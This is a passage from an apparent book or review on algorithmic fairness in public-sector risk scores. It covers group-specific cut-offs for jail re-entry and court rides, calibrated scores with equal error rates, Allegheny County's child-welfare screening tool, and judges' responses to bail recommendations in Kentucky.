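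Autor and colleagues did not test any adjustment between groups, though they note that their result resembles a common finding in research on fairness. In their experiments, models did worse when preferences were mixed into training. Theory alone does not predict this, because a model that learned perfectly would do equally well either way. They also think weighted training might do better where the early stages of learning are very easy.

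### Reaching people who have left jail

Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health care to people before they went back to jail. It had data from its mental health center, jail, police and ambulance service on residents who had a history of mental health needs and had left jail within the past three years. In *Machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) built models to predict who would be booked into jail again within a year. The program could reach 500 people in four months.

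Selecting the 500 people with the highest scores favored white people. Among those who returned to jail, the chosen models selected white people 40% to 100% more often than Black people, depending on the period. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom a program reaches, and it equals one minus the false negative rate. In a program that offers help, low recall for a group means that most of its members who need the help don't get it.

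To equalize recall, Rodolfa and colleagues took an earlier set of people whose outcomes they already knew and ranked each group separately by score. They moved down the lists together, keeping the share of later jail bookings they had reached equal across groups, and stopped at 500 people. For example, they might have stopped after the top 320 on one list and the top 180 on another. They would then select the top 320 and top 180 from those groups' new lists, where the outcomes were still unknown. This gave the groups different cut-offs without changing anyone's score.

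They measured how much precision was lost. Precision is the share of selected people who did return to jail. In a first experiment with many different models, equalizing recall between white and non-white people changed precision by an average of −0.0006, a loss of less than one correct selection for every 500 people selected. In later tests over ten periods, with white, Black and Hispanic people as separate groups, there was again almost no loss, and the ratio of white to Black recall came close to one. Results for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11% of each cohort, varied much more.

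Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the exercise on three other problems.

| Program | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | 500 | Richer and poorer neighborhoods |
| Support for students likely to drop out in El Salvador | 10,000 | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
| Help for teachers' funding appeals on the website DonorsChoose | 1,000 | Schools with more and fewer poor students |

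The DonorsChoose program was hypothetical, and the others used historical data. In each case, the unadjusted models had clear gaps in recall between groups, and setting a separate cut-off for each group narrowed those gaps with no appreciable loss of precision.

More complicated methods did no better. Picking the best model for each group worked poorly for Hispanic people, probably because a model can look good by luck when the group is small. Rodolfa and colleagues also tried a model trained to equalize false negative rates, but when they selected its top 500 people, the gap was as wide as with an ordinary model. Such training balances errors at the model's own cut-off, while a program with 500 places has to set its cut-off at the 500th person.

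These figures are for jail bookings, which depend on policing as well as illness. A program could therefore reach the same share of the people in each group who will later be booked and still miss more of the mental illness in one group.

### Why equal recall cost so little

With a single cut-off, the last person admitted from one group and the first person refused from another have almost the same risk, so swapping them barely lowers the expected number of correct selections. Each further swap lowers it more, because the program has to refuse people further above the old cut-off and admit people further below it. If people are spread evenly around the cut-off, the average loss per swap is about half the final distance between the two groups' cut-offs. If moving 30 places left the cut-offs 2 percentage points apart, the program would lose 30 × 1%, or 0.3 of a correct selection, about the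 average loss in Johnson County.

In Broward County, by contrast, equal false positive rates would have required cut-offs about 14 points apart, and the earlier estimates imply losing up to 4 points of precision. Broward's rules also detained 30% of defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that a short list helps because each group has plenty of high-risk people just below the cut-off. A program that selects a large share of people may have to move its cut-offs much further. But in Johnson County precision stayed almost the same at every list length they tried, so the number of places probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

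Errors in the scores may also be part of the explanation. If a score is the best possible estimate of risk, moving away from a single cut-off can't raise expected precision. But if the score understates one group's risk, a lower cut-off for that group corrects the error and may not reduce precision. In Johnson County, some of the changes in precision were positive and others negative, as one would expect from chance, faulty scores or both.

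A small loss of precision is also easier to accept in Johnson County than in Broward County, because mistakes there do less harm. Someone in Johnson County who would never have returned to jail may still benefit from an offer of mental health care, whereas a harmless defendant in Broward County gains nothing from detention.

### Rides to court

Sometimes an equal share does have a drawback, and people have to decide whether to accept it. In the United States, a missed court date usually leads to an arrest warrant and sometimes to days or weeks in jail. Many people miss court because they can't get there, so a city might pay for rides. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated such a program for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents, with a $10,000 budget and rides costing $5 for each mile between home and court. In the simulation, as in Boston, Black residents tended to live further from court.

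A city that wants the most court appearances should rank people by the chance that a ride will prevent a missed appearance, divided by the ride's cost. Spending $100 on people who each have a 40% chance of missing court and need a $10 ride yields four extra appearances. Spending it on people who each have a 60% chance and need a $20 ride yields three. The second group is more likely to miss court but ranks lower. Even perfectly accurate scores would therefore send most of the rides to white residents, and altering the scores would only hide who needed help.

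| Share of rides for Black residents | Black people who avoid jail | White people who avoid jail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 610 | 680 |
| 30% | 220 | 510 | 730 |
| 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 |
| 70% | 430 | 190 | 620 |
| 90% | 470 | 50 | 520 |

The total number of appearances is highest when about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. Raising their share to 50% lowers the total by 20 out of 730, or about 3%. The change in who benefits is much larger, with 135 more Black people and 155 fewer white people staying out of jail. Raising the share further, to 70%, lowers the total much more, because more than two white people are jailed for each additional Black person who avoids it.

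Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed these five options to 144 people, chosen to resemble the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Only 19% picked the option with the most appearances. The most popular choice was an even split, and many wanted to give Black residents more than half.

With so few respondents, the true figure could easily be six points higher or lower. The even split was also the middle option and matched the city's population, so some people may have picked it without weighing the numbers. Still, the poll is evidence that many people would give up some efficiency for a more equal distribution. It doesn't support a fixed rule of parity, because respondents disagreed widely about how much efficiency to give up.

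### Equal error rates from a single cut-off

Group-specific cut-offs may be unlawful or politically impossible, and a lender or court may insist on one cut-off for everyone. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a calibrated score with a single cut-off can sometimes produce equal error rates. They require the score to be calibrated and the resulting flag to have equal error rates. This does not contradict the impossibility results, which apply when both properties are required of the score or both are required of the flag.

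Their condition is that, for a cut-off of c, the share of people in each group who have the outcome must be at least c among those flagged and below c among those unflagged. If a way of flagging people meets this condition and has equal error rates across groups, one can score everyone flagged in a group at the actual outcome rate among them, and score the unflagged the same way. These scores are calibrated, and they put flagged people at or above the cut-off and unflagged people below it.

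To equalize both error rates in the first worked example, the agency flagged 390 people in group A, all with a risk of 70%, and 302 in group B, 200 with a risk of 70% and 102 with a risk of 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New score for flagged people | 70% | 50% |
| New score for unflagged people | 21% | 10% |

Any single cut-off between about 21% and 50% now flags the same people as before, so the error rates stay equal, and each score matches the actual rate in its group. With a cut-off of 60%, nobody in group B would be flagged, and the error rates could be equal only if nobody in group A were flagged either. Better information about each person widens the range of cut-offs that keep the error rates equal.

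But many people's new scores are far from their real risk. In group A, 110 people with a real risk of 70% now score 21%. In group B, 102 people with a real risk of 10% now score 50%. Reich and Vijaykumar have a method that keeps such changes as small as possible, but it still has to assign some scores partly at random. A caseworker who combined the new scores with other knowledge would have the same trouble as a doctor with a blended statin score.

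When applied to COMPAS with a cut-off of 54%, the method removed the gaps in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. A second example used a national survey to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and bills two years later. In it, a hypothetical lender approved only people with at least about a 90% chance of being able to pay.

| Method | Creditworthy people approved, more educated | Creditworthy people approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
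|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no adjustment | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All data, equal approval of creditworthy people | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive data left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Parity raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and some creditworthy people with more education no longer got loans. Leaving out sensitive data, a common way to pursue fairness, was worse for both groups and for the lender.

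Hardt and colleagues' method, which changes only the decisions, gave exactly the same approval rates and the same loss as the recalculated scores. An institution that is allowed to set different cut-offs for different groups therefore gains nothing by altering the score instead. One that isn't allowed to should also be wary of this, because the altered score depends on group membership and so still treats groups differently, in a way that is harder to see.

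### Why a flag can still mean different things

A further drawback of using a single cut-off on an unadjusted score is that flags can be right more often in one group than in another even when the score is calibrated, as Chouldechova warned. This matters most to people who see only the flag. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that calibration differs from other fairness measures in this respect. If two groups have the same spread of scores, the same share of each will be above any cut-off. If the groups have the same spread among people with the same outcome, their error rates will match at any cut-off. Calibration fixes what each score means but not how many people in each group have it, so it doesn't guarantee that flags will be right equally often in both groups.

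Benger and Ligett worked out the most accurate rule under which a flag is equally reliable in every group, and so is the absence of a flag. The rule usually differs between groups and sometimes requires a random choice among people with the same score. For COMPAS, it comes very close to flagging white defendants with scores of 7 or more and all other defendants with scores of 6 or more. It is right for 67.7% of defendants, compared with 68.1% for the most accurate rule without this constraint, a difference of four mistakes per 1,000 people if both kinds of mistake count equally.

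Equal false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for non-white defendants, so the lower one would widen the gap that ProPublica reported. A court that wants to move its cut-offs to be fairer has to choose between equal false positive rates and equally reliable flags, because that choice determines which group faces the stricter standard.

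## The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County: screeners who see a score

Most of the studies so far estimate what would happen if people followed a score or a cut-off. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, researchers can compare the decisions child-welfare staff made before and after they had a score. Since August 2016 the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff choose which reports of child neglect to investigate. Its builders did not adjust the score for parity, and staff do not have to follow it.

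A flag is harder to classify as a help or a harm here than in a courtroom or a clinic. An investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and may start a process that ends with a court placing the child in foster care. An investigation can harm a family even if it finds nothing, but a report that nobody investigates can leave a child in danger. A group that staff investigate more often may be getting too much intrusion, more of the help it needs, or both.

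### The score and the default

State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. Reports of neglect are much more common. For these, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. About 13% of the county's residents are Black, but about half of the neglect reports involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

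For each child in the household, the tool estimates the probability that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. Its inputs include earlier reports, birth records, and the family's contact with courts, jail and other county services. They do not include race. The screener sees one score for the household, the highest of any child in it.

That score is a rank from 1 to 20. The builders sorted the estimated probabilities and divided them into twenty equal bins, so a 20 means the riskiest 5% (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018, *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*). Two children who both score 19 can differ more in risk than two who score 6 and 10. As with COMPAS, calibration can only mean that children with the same score are removed from home equally often in each group. A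 screener who learns something new about a family also can't update the odds, as the doctor did by doubling them for a family history of heart attacks, because a 14 isn't a probability and can't be converted to odds.

If the score is at the top of the scale (above 17) and the household has a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. The builders called these reports "mandatory screen-ins", but a supervisor can still close one. Since November 2018, a low-risk notice has recommended closing some reports with low scores and no young children, though staff can investigate those without anyone's approval. For reports that get neither notice, the screener sees the number and there is no default.

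### Why the builders left the decision to people

Before the tool, staff could look up most of the same records, but a full search on everyone named in a call could take hours, and the county had no way to tell whether anyone had done it. Staff closed 52% of reports without investigating, and 53% of the children in those reports were the subject of a new allegation within two years. When the county reviewed cases that had ended badly, it found that staff had closed several reports in a row about the same child. Each decision was defensible by itself, but the full history suggested that staff should have investigated.

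The builders chose to predict removal because it is easy to observe and is a reasonable sign of severe maltreatment. Call screeners also don't make that decision. If they did, they could have made the tool's predictions come true by following them. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again after staff closed a report. County leaders never had much faith in that prediction because people make repeat reports for many reasons that don't call for an investigation. The builders dropped it in 2018.

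The county ruled out full automation because the tool does not use the allegation. Its inputs might include a father's jail record from years ago but not what the caller has just seen. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that it can therefore miss an emergency. The county also withholds the score from the investigators who visit the home, after an outside ethics review warned that a high score might lead them to find what they expected.

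### A score that was not well calibrated

The builders tested a close copy of the first model on 14,417 records of investigated children. They had to build the copy because their original test included siblings from the same report in both the training data and the test data, which made the model look more accurate than it was.

The copy was poorly calibrated at the top of the scale. Among children who scored 20, courts later removed 50% of Black children and 30% of white children. A white child who scored 20 had about the same risk of removal as a Black child who scored 18. A newer model had a similar fault at high scores, and its builders said they might recalibrate it separately for each group.

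Here recalibration and parity would require opposite changes to Black children's scores. Recalibration would raise the scores of high-risk Black children relative to white ones, so more Black families would fall under the default. To flag equal shares of each group, the county would have to lower Black children's scores, which already understated their risk of removal.

That argument depends on removal being equally good evidence of danger in both groups. It may not be, a problem known as label bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research which found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Pittsburgh had a bias of that size, a removal rate of 30% for white children would correspond to about 46% for equally endangered Black children, close to the 50% that the builders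 observed. The comparison is loose, since the Michigan figure covers everything from the first call onwards and the Pittsburgh one starts after the decision to investigate. But it is enough to make recalibration risky here, because recalibrating could add the courts' bias to the score.

The builders also compared error rates, using a cut-off that flagged the riskiest quarter, and found that the false positive rate was highest for mixed-race children. They did not try to equalize the rates, arguing that some imbalance is unavoidable when base rates differ and that an investigation can be justified even if the child stays at home. All these tests cover only families that the county investigated. For most other families, nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to a removal.

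### The gap before and after

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared neglect reports made before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract and still work with the county on other projects. They have an interest in a good result, so the study's design deserves attention.

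Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Some of the original gap reflected differences in the reports themselves, such as the number and ages of the children. Among similar reports with the same score, it was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.1. (The researchers calculated scores retrospectively for reports made from 2013 onwards, so they could compare like with like.)

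The estimate assumes that without the tool, investigation rates for Black and white children would have followed the same trend. That may not hold, because a state law that took effect at the end of 2014 widened the set of people who must report suspected abuse, and the opioid crisis mainly affected white families. The researchers controlled for the type of allegation, who made it, and whether it mentioned drugs. They also point out that the change was concentrated among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points from about 9. Another cause would have to affect mainly those reports too. This reasonably addresses the concern about general trends, but it wouldn't rule out a new instruction to supervisors about serious cases.

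In year-by-year estimates, the overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened again, but the reduction persisted among the highest-risk reports.

The researchers had a better comparison for removals because abuse reports go to an investigator whatever the score. The tool could not have affected those cases, but anything else that changed how the county treated Black and white families should show up in them too. Measured against this control group, the tool cut the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48% of the gap before the tool. The estimate is imprecise, significant only at the 10% level and consistent with anything from no reduction to one of about 3.5 points. A simpler before-and-after comparison without the control group gave 1.9 points with much less uncertainty. Investigators never see the score, so any effect on removals must come from a change in which families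 they visit.

A smaller gap is not an improvement if staff achieved it by leaving endangered children at home, so the researchers counted both missed cases and needless investigations. A missed case is a report that staff closed but that was followed by foster care within six months. They defined needless investigations in two ways, first as those not followed by foster care within six months, and then as those that confirmed no allegation. The figures are shares of all neglect reports, unlike the false positive and false negative rates used elsewhere.

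| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigations without foster care | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigations that confirmed nothing | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Among the highest-risk reports, staff missed fewer cases but also carried out more investigations that did not lead to foster care. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these families may have received other help, and that missing a severe case is much worse than an investigation that does not lead to foster care. Many parents would weigh the two differently. Missed cases also fell proportionally more for white children (22%) than for Black children (11%), so part of the tool's effect was probably to send investigators to high-risk white families they would not otherwise have visited.

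### What the tool would have done alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), none of whom had built the tool, asked in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* what would have happened if the county had taken people out of the process. For reports from August 2016 to May 2018, they supposed that the county had investigated every one with a score of 15 or more, the point where the screen changed from "medium" to "high" risk.

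| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Staff investigated about 2,400 fewer Black children and 400 more white children than the imagined rule would have. The cut-off of 15 is one of the least favorable to the tool, but staff produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than the tool would have at any cut-off of 10 or higher.

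One study credits the tool with reducing the racial gap, and the other credits people with reducing the tool's gap. Both can be right because they use different baselines. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the bottom row of the table with the top one, which shows the effect of the change the county actually made. Cheng and colleagues compare the bottom row with the middle one, which represents a policy the county says it never intended to adopt. A tool whose own recommendations are more unequal than people's decisions can still make those decisions more equal if it draws attention to families that people had overlooked or leads different screeners to treat similar families alike.

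The two datasets differ on how the gap closed. In the table, staff investigated a larger share of both groups after 2016, and the increase was larger for white children. In the longer series, which starts in 2010, the investigation rate fell by about 4 points for reports involving Black children and barely changed for those involving white children. The table counts children and the longer series counts reports, and their baselines cover different years. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who regards an investigation as a harm, because only the longer series shows a lower investigation rate for Black families.

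Cheng and colleagues are also cautious about crediting the tool, because the county introduced it for everyone at once, without a trial, while other policies were changing. An official 2019 evaluation, which they summarize, found that the tool improved the accuracy of decisions to investigate but may have slightly reduced the accuracy of decisions to close reports. It also found a smaller racial gap in investigations but possibly a larger one in accuracy.

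### Were the overrides good decisions?

Accurate scores can produce gaps like the tool's 20-point one, so that gap does not show that the tool was biased. The smaller gap also does not show that staff were right.

Cheng and colleagues tried to settle this by measuring accuracy. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to close a report as correct if neither happened. By that measure, the tool alone would have been right 51% of the time, and staff were right 46.5% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the measure has a serious weakness because the decision affects the outcome. An investigation makes a removal more likely, because only the county can start the removal process, and closing a report probably makes another report more likely.

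Their figures also allow a rough check on the overrides. Supervisors closed the reports of 21% of the children above the default, and 32% of all children above the default later had one of the two outcomes. The accuracy figures for this group imply that about 37% of the children whose reports supervisors closed had a recorded outcome, compared with 31% of those they investigated. If supervisors had been good at picking out the safer families, the first figure should have been lower, so the smaller racial gap is not evidence of better judgment. The higher figure does not prove that the overrides were mistakes, since some of the children were probably reported again because nobody had looked into the first report.

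In 2021 the researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, who said they judged whether the child was safe now. They considered whether there was food in the fridge, whether a parent was using drugs, and whether the child was often left alone. Several thought that removal within two years, which the score predicts, had little to do with immediate safety. One screener wanted to close a report with a score of 20, about a family with a long history of county services, because the child was already in custody. Another wanted to investigate a mother of four, despite a score of only 11, because the report combined drug use, young children, truancy and untreated dental problems.

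Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public agencies and too low if they didn't. Black families in the county have more of these records on average, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap even if screeners didn't consider race. Five screeners said they allowed for the possibility that people report Black families too readily, although most said they did not base the decision itself on race.

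People who advise leaving scores unadjusted hope for this arrangement, in which the score summarizes the records and a person adds what the records leave out. But in the builders' own data from the first year, supervisors overrode nearly one in four of the "mandatory" investigations, some much more often than others, and the builders found the overrides hard to explain. Decisions followed the screener's own rating of risk and safety much more closely than the score. As Chouldechova and colleagues put it, fairness is a property of the whole process and not only of the model, so even a perfectly fair score might have had little effect on who was investigated.

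### When the score was wrong

A software fault let researchers test whether staff notice a wrong score. For well over a year, the software miscalculated some of the inputs. It often recorded a zero for families who had had earlier contact with an agency, so when the displayed score was wrong, it was usually too low. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the county's databases.

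De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have produced. Staff changed their decisions once they had the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the same pattern with different methods. When two reports showed the same score, staff were more likely to investigate the one whose true score was higher. They had evidently picked up from the records some of what the faulty score left out. (The two groups of researchers who date the repair disagree: Cheng and Chouldechova put it in February 2019, and Cheng and colleagues treat scores after December 2017 as correct.)

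This is good evidence that experienced people don't simply obey a score, and a strong argument against automating the decision. It is weaker evidence that a distorted score is harmless. Staff in Pittsburgh could correct the score because the missing facts were on another screen, but a doctor who sees a statin score adjusted for parity has no such record to check.

The ability to depart from the score may also depend on the screener. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the tool, with 16 who joined later and 49 temporary staff. The three groups handled reports with similar scores. The senior screeners recommended investigation more often at every score, and the newer staff's decisions followed the score more closely. The researchers found no evidence that senior screeners were better at compensating for the faulty scores, and they could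 not tell whose decisions were better. But if new recruits rely more on the tool, the county's screening process may differ from the one researchers studied in 2017 once the senior screeners have left.

They also found that staff investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about white children at almost every displayed score. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the software fault and the details of each case. Rittenhouse and colleagues' finding is less favorable. They estimate that staff were 9% to 10% more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment before the tool arrived, and still 6% to 7% more likely afterward.

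### Scores without a default

Several other places have given staff a score without telling them what to do with it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which teams decided on 4,681 reported families and could consult a score for only some of them. The score ran from 1 to 20 and was based on the risk of foster care. Because chance decided which families' scores were available, the trial avoids the doubts about trends that affect the Pittsburgh study. Access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries, and it narrowed racial gaps in contact with child protection, especially among low-risk children. Injuries are also a better outcome measure than removals, since child-welfare staff don't decide who gets hurt. But only about 4% of the children involved with the agency there were Black, so the result on racial gaps is based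 on few Black families.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County with 4,752 referrals, in which supervisors received a score along with the usual case records. Supervisors who received the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, and fewer children were reported again. The trial found no evidence that racial gaps widened. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) covers 121 counties in eight states and finds that adopting such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%, mainly among Black, Hispanic and low-risk children. An effect that small is easy to confuse with the effects of other changes in the counties that adopted the tools.

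During another randomized trial, Douglas County, Colorado, let researchers record the meetings at which small teams decided which reports to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed the transcripts, which covered 207 reports. Teams with access to the score discussed each report before looking at its score.

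If the score matched the caseworkers' own judgment, they moved on. If it was in the middle of the scale, they ignored it. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. If the score differed from their judgment, they usually explained it away, saying it gave too much weight to old records or missed something in the report. A high score changed the decision in only two cases, and there was no significant association between scores and decisions.

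Some of their reasons were good, but they also reveal a problem with how the score was presented. The screen showed the share of children removed at each score, from under 5% at scores below 9 to 35% at a score of 20. Caseworkers never discussed those percentages. They could have agreed to investigate anyone above a 10% risk, but instead they treated a high score as a reason to investigate, a low score as a reason not to, and a 12 as neither. The case for calibrated scores depends on readers knowing what a score means. Here the screen showed the percentages, but the training had not taught caseworkers to use them.

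The transcripts come from the tool's first months in one county, and staff knew researchers were recording them. The authors warn against assuming that people elsewhere would behave the same way.

### The critics and the county

Some critics object to the tool regardless of how staff use it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights, argued in 2023 that the tool's builders had presented policy decisions as technical ones. One example was the decision to show only the highest score in a household. Another was the use of records that a family can never get rid of, so that a parent's old contact with jail or mental health services counts against the children for years.

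The first example, using the highest child's score for the whole household, can affect racial groups differently. Reports involving Black children tend to involve more children, and the highest of four scores will usually be higher than the highest of two, even if each child's risk is the same. A large family can therefore come under the default even if its children are at no greater risk than those in a smaller family. Using the highest score is defensible because a screener must decide about the whole household and wants to know about the child in most danger, but accuracy alone does not require it.

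Earlier critics, including the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, argued that a tool built on public records subjects the poor to closer scrutiny, because families who pay for private therapy don't appear in the county's data. They also feared that the county might one day save money by automating the decision. Cheng and colleagues report that county officials, in reply to such critics, say they never use the tool to make the whole decision, and that it might be unethical not to use it, given its accuracy. The officials also say that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score.

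The reply about benefits is weaker than it sounds because, as one supervisor told the researchers, families on benefits may also have more of the other records that raise a score, such as criminal or mental health records. The claim about accuracy holds for predicting removals, the outcome critics distrust. The first reply has the best evidence behind it, since staff do depart from the tool. But it doesn't answer the complaint about old records, because when a family falls under the default, a screener can't close the report unless a supervisor steps in.

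Oregon stopped using a similar tool after people raised concerns about its effect on Black families, and California dropped its plans for one partly for the same reason. These concerns are not unreasonable, but a fair assessment has to compare decisions made with the tool to those people would make without it. In Allegheny County, screeners' decisions were more unequal before the county introduced the tool.

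### Discretion or the default?

Before 2016, staff in Pittsburgh had more discretion and the racial gap was larger, so discretion can't by itself explain why the gap narrowed. But it did prevent the much larger gap that the tool alone would have produced.

The default probably explains much of the improvement, even though it applies to a larger share of Black children (37%) than white children (22%) in the data used by Cheng and colleagues. Staff had already been investigating high-risk Black families more often than white families with equally high scores, so a rule that pushes all of them towards investigation has more room to raise the white rate. If staff had followed the default every time, the gap among these families would have been zero, although the default would still have applied to a larger share of Black families.

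One can roughly estimate its share. About 29% of the children in those data were above the default. If the highest-risk band made up a similar share of the reports studied by Rittenhouse and colleagues, the 6-point reduction within that band would account for about 1.8 of the 3.1 points by which the gap narrowed among reports with the same score. That would leave a little over a point for reports where the screener saw only a number. Even in the top band, some of the effect may have come from the warning itself rather than the need for a supervisor's approval.

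Other evidence supports this. The builders found that staff closed a much smaller share of reports once the score reached 18, where the default begins. The reduction in the gap lasted among high-risk reports but faded overall. In Douglas County, where no score triggered an automatic action, caseworkers rarely changed their minds. The trial by Grimon and Mills is the main evidence against this, because a score with no default reduced both injuries and racial gaps.

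This complicates the advice to give people an accurate score and let them decide. The county left the score unadjusted and the final decision to a person, but it also made one decision easier than the other, and the fairness gains are clearest where it did so. This default is a cut-off that applies equally to every family. It needs no parity adjustment, but it depends on a given score indicating the same risk for Black and white children at the cut-off, and the builders found that it didn't. The county could separate the effect of the default from the effect of the information by randomly replacing the high-risk notice with a plain score for some reports near the cut-off.

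## Courts in Kentucky and Virginia: judges who depart from the score

Allegheny County introduced its score and its default together, so researchers can't cleanly separate their effects. Kentucky's bail judges already had a risk rating when the state attached a recommendation to it in 2011. Virginia gave judges a similar tool for sentencing. Judges in both states were free to disagree and often did, so researchers can use their decisions to test the assumption that an expert will make good use of an accurate score.

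### A recommendation added to a rating

In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within a day of an arrest and describes the case. The judge sets bail in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers rated defendants with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about their criminal record. Scores ranged from 0 to 24 points, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Judges heard only the label "low" (0 to 5 points), "moderate" (6 to 13) or "high" (14 or more).

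A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A judge who disagreed only had to give the pretrial officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk." The law did not change how defendants were scored or labeled. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 cases to compare these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation.

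Before the law, judges waived money bail in 31% of cases. The recommendation raised that share by 15 percentage points among the defendants it covered, so judges still required money bail for more than half of them.

Some of this increase might have come from the risk labels, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation alone raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, from about 16%, among defendants just below the high-risk line. The rate also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, among people charged with misdemeanors who had zero risk points, even though any judge could tell they were low-risk.

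The recommendation therefore changed decisions without giving judges much new information. Albright attributes this to a change in who would get the blame. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may lose votes. Suppose that requiring money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and that a judge assigns a penalty of 1 to each jailing and 5 to each crime after a lenient decision. Requiring money bail then carries an average penalty of 0.5, so the judge waives it only for defendants whose risk is below 10%. If the legislature's recommendation halves the blame that falls on the judge, the penalty for a crime drops to 2.5 and the cut-off rises to 20%.

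The case for unadjusted scores assumes that the decision maker's cut-off reflects the harms and benefits to everyone affected. An elected judge's cut-off may also reflect harm to the judge, and better calibration doesn't change that.

Labels also affected bail decisions when the recommendation was the same. After the law, low-risk and moderate-risk defendants got the same recommendation, but scoring 5 points (low risk) instead of 6 (moderate risk) still raised the chance of lenient bail by about 10 percentage points. Those defendants differ little in risk, and a judge who saw the points or a percentage would have had little reason to treat them so differently.

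Waiving money bail also doesn't always lead to an additional release, because some defendants would have paid. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac reported that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Stevenson's study of the Kentucky law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases, and both faded as judges returned to their old habits.

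### Same score, different bail

In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright compared Black and white defendants. Before the law, judges waived money bail for 30% of Black defendants and 31% of white defendants. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. After the law, white defendants were consistently more likely to get lenient bail than Black defendants with exactly the same number of risk-score points.

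If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them were rated high-risk. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Kentucky's judges made decisions more unequal than the tool alone would have, while staff in Allegheny County made them less unequal.

Most of the racial difference was between judges, rather than from individual judges giving white defendants the benefit of the doubt. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Once Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher had a response to the recommendation that was about 4 points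 smaller.

Albright suggests that judges in more mixed counties may have felt the recommendation gave them less political cover. But those counties differ in other ways, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant after Albright controlled for whether a county was rural. Whatever the reason, a state that looked only for judges who treated their own Black and white defendants differently would miss most of the problem.

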